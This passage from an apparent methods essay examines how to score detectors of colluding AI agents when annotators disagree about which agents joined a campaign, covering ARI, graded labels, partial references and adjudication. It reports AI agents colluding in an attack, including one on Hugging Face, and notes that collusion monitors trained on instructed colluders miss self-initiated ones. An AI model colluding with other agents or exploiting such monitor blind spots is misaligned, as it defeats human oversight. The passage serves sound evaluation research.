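In *NOTRIX*, Su, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested their system, which groups data-science notebooks by the order and mix of their steps, such as preparing data or training a model. Two outside researchers each sorted six sets of 18 notebooks into groups without seeing the system's answer. Su and colleagues then scored the system against each researcher's grouping separately and treated neither as correct. They used the level of agreement between annotators more carefully than evaluators who treat it as the best score a system could achieve.

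| Measure | Annotators with each other | System with the annotators, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.269 | 0.287 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.527 | 0.524 |
| Notebooks in matching groups | 60.2% | 63.9% |

Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. The last row counts matches under the most favourable pairing of the two sets of groups.

The system agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that doesn't mean it scored as high as possible. A system that copied one annotator perfectly would have an ARI of 1 with that person and 0.269 with the other, for an average of 0.63, more than twice what the actual system achieved. The figures support the more modest conclusion, which Su and colleagues draw, that the system's groupings resembled what another person might have produced.

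Even that conclusion depends on the test's design. The annotators had to make exactly four groups, so they couldn't disagree about the number. They also saw each notebook as a strip of coloured blocks based on the system's classification of its contents, which may have steered them towards the distinctions the system uses. With only six sets, a difference of 0.017 in ARI is too small to show that the system agreed with people better than they agreed with each other.

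In the invented example, the middle detector clearly does exceed the annotators' agreement. Its ARI is 0.66 with A and 0.72 with B, while A and B score only 0.43 with each other. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- **The annotators made independent mistakes.** If each is right about 90% of the agents, they will agree about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect detector will agree with each about 90%. The detector deserves its higher score.
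- **The annotators used different rules.** A detector that splits the difference, as the middle one does, will be closer to each annotator than they are to each other, though it may follow no sensible rule itself.
- **The detector learned from one of them.** It will then agree closely with that annotator and no better than anyone else with the other.

An evaluator can distinguish the last case by checking whether the detector's agreement is lopsided. To tell independent mistakes from different rules, the evaluator has to ask the annotators to explain their labels for the disputed agents. If they change their minds after looking again, they probably made mistakes.

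Disagreement between annotators is still a useful warning that a low score may not be caused by the detector. In Kummerfeld and colleagues' test samples, annotator agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and the model's F-score from 11 to 40. The two were strongly correlated (0.77), so the model tended to do worse on samples that annotators labelled less consistently.

Settling the disputes first can also raise a system's score. Kummerfeld and colleagues had one person resolve every disagreement in their test data. On a second channel, a model scored 1.8 to 4.3 points lower against the two original annotators' labels than against the resolved labels, depending on the measure. The researchers suggest that resolving the disagreements removed annotators' mistakes, which is plausible because they found that one option was often clearly wrong. But some cases were ambiguous, and for those the resolved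 labels record one person's preference.

### Detectors that learn one annotator's boundary

A detector trained on A's labels would learn to leave out agents that read a shared plan without acting on it. Training it on more of A's labels would only make it leave them out more consistently. If the evaluator also tests it against A's labels, the detector could score close to 1, and the evaluator could not tell from the result that B would have set the campaign boundary differently.

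Kummerfeld and colleagues provide some evidence of this effect. Micha Elsner and Eugene Charniak had labelled conversations from the second channel in 2008, and the newer team labelled the same text again. Training Elsner and Charniak's system on each set of labels and scoring it on both gave these percentages of overlap with the reference conversations:

| Labels used for training | Scored on the 2008 labels | Scored on the newer labels |
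|---|---|---|
| 2008 labels | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Newer labels | 51.1 | 59.7 |

Each version of the system did better than the other on the labels it was trained on. The gap was small on the 2008 labels and larger on the newer ones. The result is only suggestive, because all the text came from a single channel and, on one of the two other measures, the version trained on the 2008 labels was slightly ahead on both sets of labels. Still, it shows how the ranking of two systems can reverse when the labels change.

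Changing the labels doesn't always change which system ranks higher. In another experiment, Kummerfeld and colleagues divided the same chat logs into conversations in two ways, once with an older set of rules and once with their own model. They trained two dialogue systems to pick the next message in a conversation. Both systems did better when trained and tested on the same version, even though the older version had nine times as many training conversations. But the same system scored higher in all four combinations of training and test data. A ranking is more likely to stay the same under different labels when one system is better overall than when the systems differ mainly in where they draw the boundary.

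NARCBench may have a similar problem, because its classifier is trained on agents that were told to collude. In a test where agents approved each other's work without being told to, three of the five methods were close to chance and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. The setting also differed from the training data in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, a detector trained on instructed colluders may miss agents that join a campaign on their own initiative.

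Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident. They placed a note asking for help on a shared message board and ran groups of four agents 1,152 times. At least two agents read the note in 153 of the runs, but only four agents in total posted a solution in those runs. If a run counts as collusive only when an agent posts a solution, there are at most four collusive runs on which to judge a detector, compared with 153 if reading the note is enough.

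## Ways to label and score when the boundary stays disputed

Annotators A and B could disagree about agents 7 to 10 for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. One of them may have misread the logs, the logs may lack the evidence to settle the question, or the definition of a campaign may not cover what these agents did.

### Finding the cause

An evaluator can usually find the cause by asking the annotators to look again:

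1. Each annotator rereads the disputed agents' logs without seeing the other's labels. A label that changes was probably a mistake.
2. The evaluator gives both annotators any further records. If a label changes now, the problem was missing evidence.
3. Annotators who still disagree write down the rule they are using. If each label is right under its own rule, the definition is the cause.

The closest published evidence comes from failure attribution, the task of finding which agent and which step caused a group of agents to fail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failed runs from an earlier benchmark. That benchmark's logs contained what the agents had written but not the instructions and messages they had received. In at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably tell what had gone wrong. The researchers built a benchmark of 220 failures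 with complete logs, and an automated method found the right agent in 66% of them and the right step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the details of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

People also disagreed when labelling the new benchmark, so missing evidence doesn't explain all the disagreement. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step.

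In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts read 289 complete logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by exactly two, and 56.1% by only one. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to differing views of what the agents should have done. In one illustration, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults them for writing code, while another finds either approach acceptable.

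These percentages can't show how many of the lone labels were different views rather than mistakes. But the experts also recorded a reason for each label and what the agent should have done instead, so a reader can check individual cases. Campaign annotators could do the same for each disputed agent.

Chen and colleagues left less to the annotator's view of a good strategy by defining the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it lets it through, an annotator following this rule would blame the checker. Someone could reasonably blame the first agent instead, but two annotators who follow the rule should at least give the same answer.

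Agreement also doesn't prove that the evidence was complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a language model that checked changes to customers' orders before an agent made them. The software gave the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status began at character 950, and the model rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. A second checker given the same shortened text might well have agreed with the rejections.

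### Clearer rules and adjudication

Im also tested whether a clearer rule would make annotators agree more often. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Two annotators independently labelled 120 conversations and agreed on whether the agent had complied with company policy in 65.0% of them. They then met once and decided to judge compliance by the final outcome, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it along the way. After both had relabelled the conversations, they agreed on 74.2%, or 11 more conversations than before.

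Cohen's kappa fell slightly after the meeting, from 0.317 to 0.306, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to 0.63. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. A reader who saw only one of these statistics could conclude either that the meeting had achieved nothing or that it had nearly doubled agreement, depending on which one it was.

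According to the published figures, one annotator found 37 conversations non-compliant after the meeting and the other found 20, but they had only 13 in common. The stricter annotator alone faulted 24, and the more lenient one alone faulted 7. Random slips would probably have produced a more even split, so the two were probably still applying different standards. An evaluator can make the same check on campaign labels. In the running example, the split is 4 to 0, since B adds four agents and A adds none.

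The main objection to clearer rules is that they can produce agreement by changing the question. Under the outcome rule, an agent that broke company policy and then repaired the damage counts as compliant. A similar rule for campaigns would leave out an agent that joined an attack and withdrew before doing any harm. That rule may suit someone assessing damage, but not someone who wants to know which agents were willing to attack.

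In a second meeting, the annotators settled the 80 remaining disputes, which were spread over 62 conversations and three questions. They wrote a reason for each decision and could leave a case unresolved, though they never did. They also added a rule for customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation, and applied it to all seven conversations it affected.

Adjudication gives an evaluator one set of labels, but it can make a disputed case look settled. Im and a colleague were the two annotators, so outsiders might have decided some cases differently. The study partly answers this objection by keeping the original labels. When Im rescored the automatic evaluators using only the labels that had not needed adjudication, their ranking stayed the same on two questions but changed on the third, policy compliance, so Im makes no claim about which evaluator judges compliance best. Anyone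 who adjudicates campaign labels should run the same check before ranking detectors.

With more annotators, an evaluator can estimate how reliable each one is. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, did this for experts marking brief disturbances in sleep recordings. They grouped marks that were close together in time, then jointly estimated which disturbances were real and how reliable each expert was. This method is useful when annotators make independent mistakes, but when they follow different rules, it might rate the minority as unreliable even though they applied their own rule perfectly.

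### Dropping disputed agents

An evaluator can also remove the cases that have no single defensible answer. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to risky situations. Three annotators labelled each of 251 items, and reviewers then dropped eight. Four of these had an ambiguous context with no clear request from the user, and the other four had several defensible labels that the labelling scheme didn't decide between.

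Shang and colleagues kept eleven items on which all three annotators had given different answers, and recorded each final label separately from the annotators' individual labels. They lost only 3% of the sample, whereas dropping the roughly 500 agents that used the main message board in July but did not attack Hugging Face would remove 42% of the board's users.

Without agents 7 to 10, the test no longer distinguishes between the narrow, middle and wide detectors, but it can still catch clear mistakes. For example, a detector that reported only agents 1 to 5 would have an ARI of 0.78 on the sixteen remaining agents.

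Removing hard cases can also make a system look much better than it is. Shang and colleagues compared the majority verdict of five language models with the final human labels. The verdict matched the human labels on 76.5% of the 226 items that had a majority verdict, but scoring only the 86 items on which all five models agreed would have raised that figure to 97.7%. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, describe the same problem with malware. When researchers label files by a majority vote of antivirus programs, the difficult files often get no label and are left out of the test.

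Excluding a case makes sense when the context has too little information for anyone to label it. But when annotators disagree about the definition, exclusion removes the cases that the evaluator most needs to examine.

### Graded labels

For each pair of agents, an evaluator can use the share of annotators who grouped the pair together as the target, instead of choosing one answer. Under the singleton encoding, both A and B group the 15 pairs among agents 1 to 6, so those pairs have a target of 1. B alone groups another 30 pairs, which have a target of 0.5. The remaining pairs have a target of 0. A detector's error is the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between its answer and the target.

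The narrow detector outputs 0 for each of the 30 disputed pairs, and the wide detector outputs 1. Both outputs are 0.5 away from the target, which gives an error of 0.25 per pair and 7.5 in total. The middle detector joins 13 of the pairs and separates 17, and its error is also 7.5. Only a detector that reports uncertainty can have a lower error on these pairs. The last column below adds a third annotator who includes agents 1 to 8.

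| Detector | Error, two annotators | Error, three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (1–6) | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Middle (1–8) | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Wide (1–10) | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Gives each disputed pair 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first three detectors therefore tie only because there are exactly two annotators. With three annotators, the detector that matches the majority scores best among those that give yes-or-no answers.

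Graded labels work best when annotators disagree because the evidence is thin. In that case, it is reasonable for a detector to give agents 7 to 10 a 50% chance of belonging to the campaign. But if the four agents clearly read the plan and did nothing else, the annotators know what happened and disagree only about whether it counts as belonging. The detector's 50% is then a prediction of how they will vote, which doesn't help an overseer decide whether to stop the agents.

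Even for prediction, a separate percentage for each agent is not enough. If a detector gives agents 7 to 10 each an independent 50% chance of belonging to the campaign, any given pair has only a 25% chance of both belonging, and the detector's error over the six pairs is 0.375 instead of 0. To match the annotators exactly, it must also report that either all four agents belong or none do.

In and colleagues rank steps by the share of annotators who marked them, so that a developer can start with those that everyone marked. They score a system's ranking with nDCG, which gives more credit for items near the top of a list. In one version, an item's credit is the share of annotators who marked it, divided by log2(position + 1). The score is the sum of these credits divided by the highest sum any ranking could achieve.

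For the twenty agents, a list that puts agents 1 to 6 first and agents 7 to 10 next scores 1. A list of only agents 1 to 6 scores 0.84, hardly more than the 0.83 for a list that puts the four disputed agents ahead of those six. Adding the ten uninvolved agents to the end of a list doesn't lower its score. The measure can therefore help an investigator decide which logs to read first, but it can't test where a detector draws the boundary.

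The ranking can also mislead. In and colleagues suggest that steps marked by fewer annotators usually deserve lower priority. But in an attack, the agent that only one annotator noticed might be the one holding a stolen password.

### Core and peripheral members

Labellers can use three tiers instead of a yes-or-no label: core members that every annotator includes, peripheral members that only some include, and uninvolved agents that none include. *Clustering with Confidence* (2016) describes a similar approach in *cluster analysis*, the automatic sorting of data into groups. The method resamples the data repeatedly and estimates how often items land in the same group. Items that stay together often enough form core clusters, and the others become "weak points". In the reported experiments, leaving out the weak points made the clusters more consistent.

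In the running example, agents 1 to 6 are the core, agents 7 to 10 are peripheral, and agents 11 to 20 are uninvolved. All three detectors report the whole core and no uninvolved agents, but one reports none of the peripheral agents, another reports two, and the third reports all four. An evaluator can publish these counts without calling any detector wrong, and an overseer can then choose a narrow or wide detector to suit the purpose.

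However, tiers based on votes still don't show why annotators disagreed. An agent could be labelled peripheral because its role was minor, its log was incomplete, or one annotator was careless.

Tiers based on conduct avoid this problem. Labellers could put agents that acted on the plan in the core, agents that only read it in the periphery, and all other agents outside. However, this adds a second boundary to argue about. Two labellers who previously disagreed only about whether readers were members may now also disagree about whether an agent that answered one question was core or peripheral.

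### Bounds from a partial reference

Sometimes an evaluator knows that certain agents worked together but not how far the campaign extended. Joyce and colleagues developed a method for malware that uses this kind of partial knowledge. They start with small groups whose members almost certainly belong together. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether any two of these groups also belong together.

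Joyce and colleagues define precision and recall differently from B-cubed. To calculate precision, the evaluator matches each reported group with the reference group that shares the most items with it, adds up the shared items, and divides the total by the number of items. To calculate recall, the evaluator does the same but starts from the reference groups. Joyce and colleagues prove that precision measured against the partial reference can't be higher than the true precision, and that recall measured this way can't be lower than the true recall.

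For the twenty agents, a partial reference could group agents 1 to 6 and leave each of the others on its own. This is consistent with both A's and B's labels, because B only adds agents to the same group.

| Detector | Precision is at least | Recall is at most | Recall against B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Wide | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

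The limit on recall is 1 for every detector, so it can't help choose between them. The limit on precision favours the narrow detector, which is the worst of the three by B's labels. Joyce and colleagues warn that these limits can't prove that one system is better than another. They allow cautious comparisons only between similar systems, such as two versions of the same classifier, and only after checking that the limits fall as the system's answer gets worse.

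The method rests on several assumptions:

- **There is a true grouping.** When annotators use different definitions, the partial reference has to fit each of their groupings.
- **The evaluator can cap the number of errors.** If up to *e* of *m* items may be in the wrong group, the precision limit falls by *e*/*m* and the recall limit rises by the same amount.
- **The known groups are reasonably complete.** A reference that leaves every agent single contains no errors, but it guarantees perfect precision to a detector that reports nothing.

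For malware files grouped by matching technical details, Joyce and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in about 1% of the data. In an assumed population of 20,000 agents, that would be 200 agents. This allowance would move each limit by only 0.01, but 200 agents is 40% of the 500 in dispute between the attackers and the board users. The proofs also don't cover the ARI or B-cubed.

A partial reference is better suited to catching inflated results. If a detector has a recall of 0.95 on a small labelled test but at most 0.80 on a large partial reference, the small test was probably too easy.

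An evaluator can list every full grouping that might be right and report the lowest and highest ARI across them. If each of agents 7 to 10 could independently be in or out of the campaign, there are 2⁴ = 16 such groupings. *A Distributional Approach for Soft Clustering Comparison and Evaluation* (Campagner, Ciucci and Denœux, 2022) develops this idea for any measure that compares two groupings.

| Detector | ARI range, A's and B's labels only | ARI range, all 16 references |
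|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.43–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Middle | 0.66–0.72 | 0.46–1.00 |
| Wide | 0.43–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |

The middle detector loses most of its advantage in the last column. Its lowest score comes from a reference that includes agents 9 and 10 but leaves out agents 7 and 8. If evidence about each agent is missing, that reference is possible and the evaluator should use all 16 references. If the four agents did exactly the same thing and only the definition is in dispute, the evaluator should use only A's and B's labels.

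The number of possible references doubles with each disputed agent. Campagner and colleagues prove that no known method can, in general, find the exact range efficiently, and they suggest estimating it from random samples. But if an evaluator flipped a coin for each of the 500 disputed board users, nearly every sample would include about half of them. The samples would almost certainly miss the two groupings that annotators had proposed, so the evaluator should add those by hand.

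### Publishing every annotator's labels

The simplest remedy is to publish each annotator's partition and score every detector against each one. Nobody has to decide which annotator was right, and readers can use the labels that suit their purpose. Recomputing the scores doesn't require the logs, because ARI and B-cubed use only the groupings. A developer could replace agents' names with numbers and publish the labels even if the logs contained stolen credentials.

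With three detectors, five annotators and two measures, this approach produces 30 scores, and a company could advertise the highest. The evaluator can limit this by naming the main score before running the detectors. The annotators may also share a blind spot, especially if they work for the same organisation, so the range of scores reflects only the views of those who took part.

Publishing each annotator's labels separately should be the default, because an evaluator can calculate votes, tiers and graded targets from them later but can't recover the individual labels from a merged set.

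### A worked report

Suppose an overseer wants to know which of the twenty agents to stop. The instructions define a member as an agent that "took part in the shared plan". Agents 7 to 10 opened the plan and did nothing else with it. After rereading complete logs, A still says that opening a plan isn't taking part, and B still says that it is. The evaluator could report the labels like this:

| What to state | Entry |
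|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which agents to stop |
| Definition | A member took part in the shared plan; the rule doesn't cover agents that only read it |
| Item | One agent |
| Population | 20 agents, of which 10 are uninvolved |
| Encoding | Singleton: each agent outside the campaign forms a group of one |
| Evidence | Complete logs for all 20 agents, the same for both annotators |
| Agreement | Dice overlap of 0.75 and ARI of 0.43, with four disputed agents |
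| Cause of dispute | The definition; neither annotator changed a label after rereading |

The detector scores follow, with a detector that reports nothing as a baseline:

| Detector | ARI against A | ARI against B | Undisputed members found | Disputed agents reported | Uninvolved agents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.43 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.72 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
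| Wide | 0.43 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 |

The evaluator should report the score against each annotator as well as the range. The narrow and wide detectors both score between 0.43 and 1.00, so the range alone would make them look identical, although one would stop four more agents than the other. The middle detector has the smallest range, from 0.66 to 0.72, but only because it splits four agents that behaved alike.

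The overseer can now settle the definition without new labels. If agents that have read the plan could still carry it out, the overseer should count them as members and use the scores against B, where the wide detector does better. If stopping an agent that only read the plan would destroy useful work for no benefit, the overseer should use the scores against A, where the narrow detector does better.
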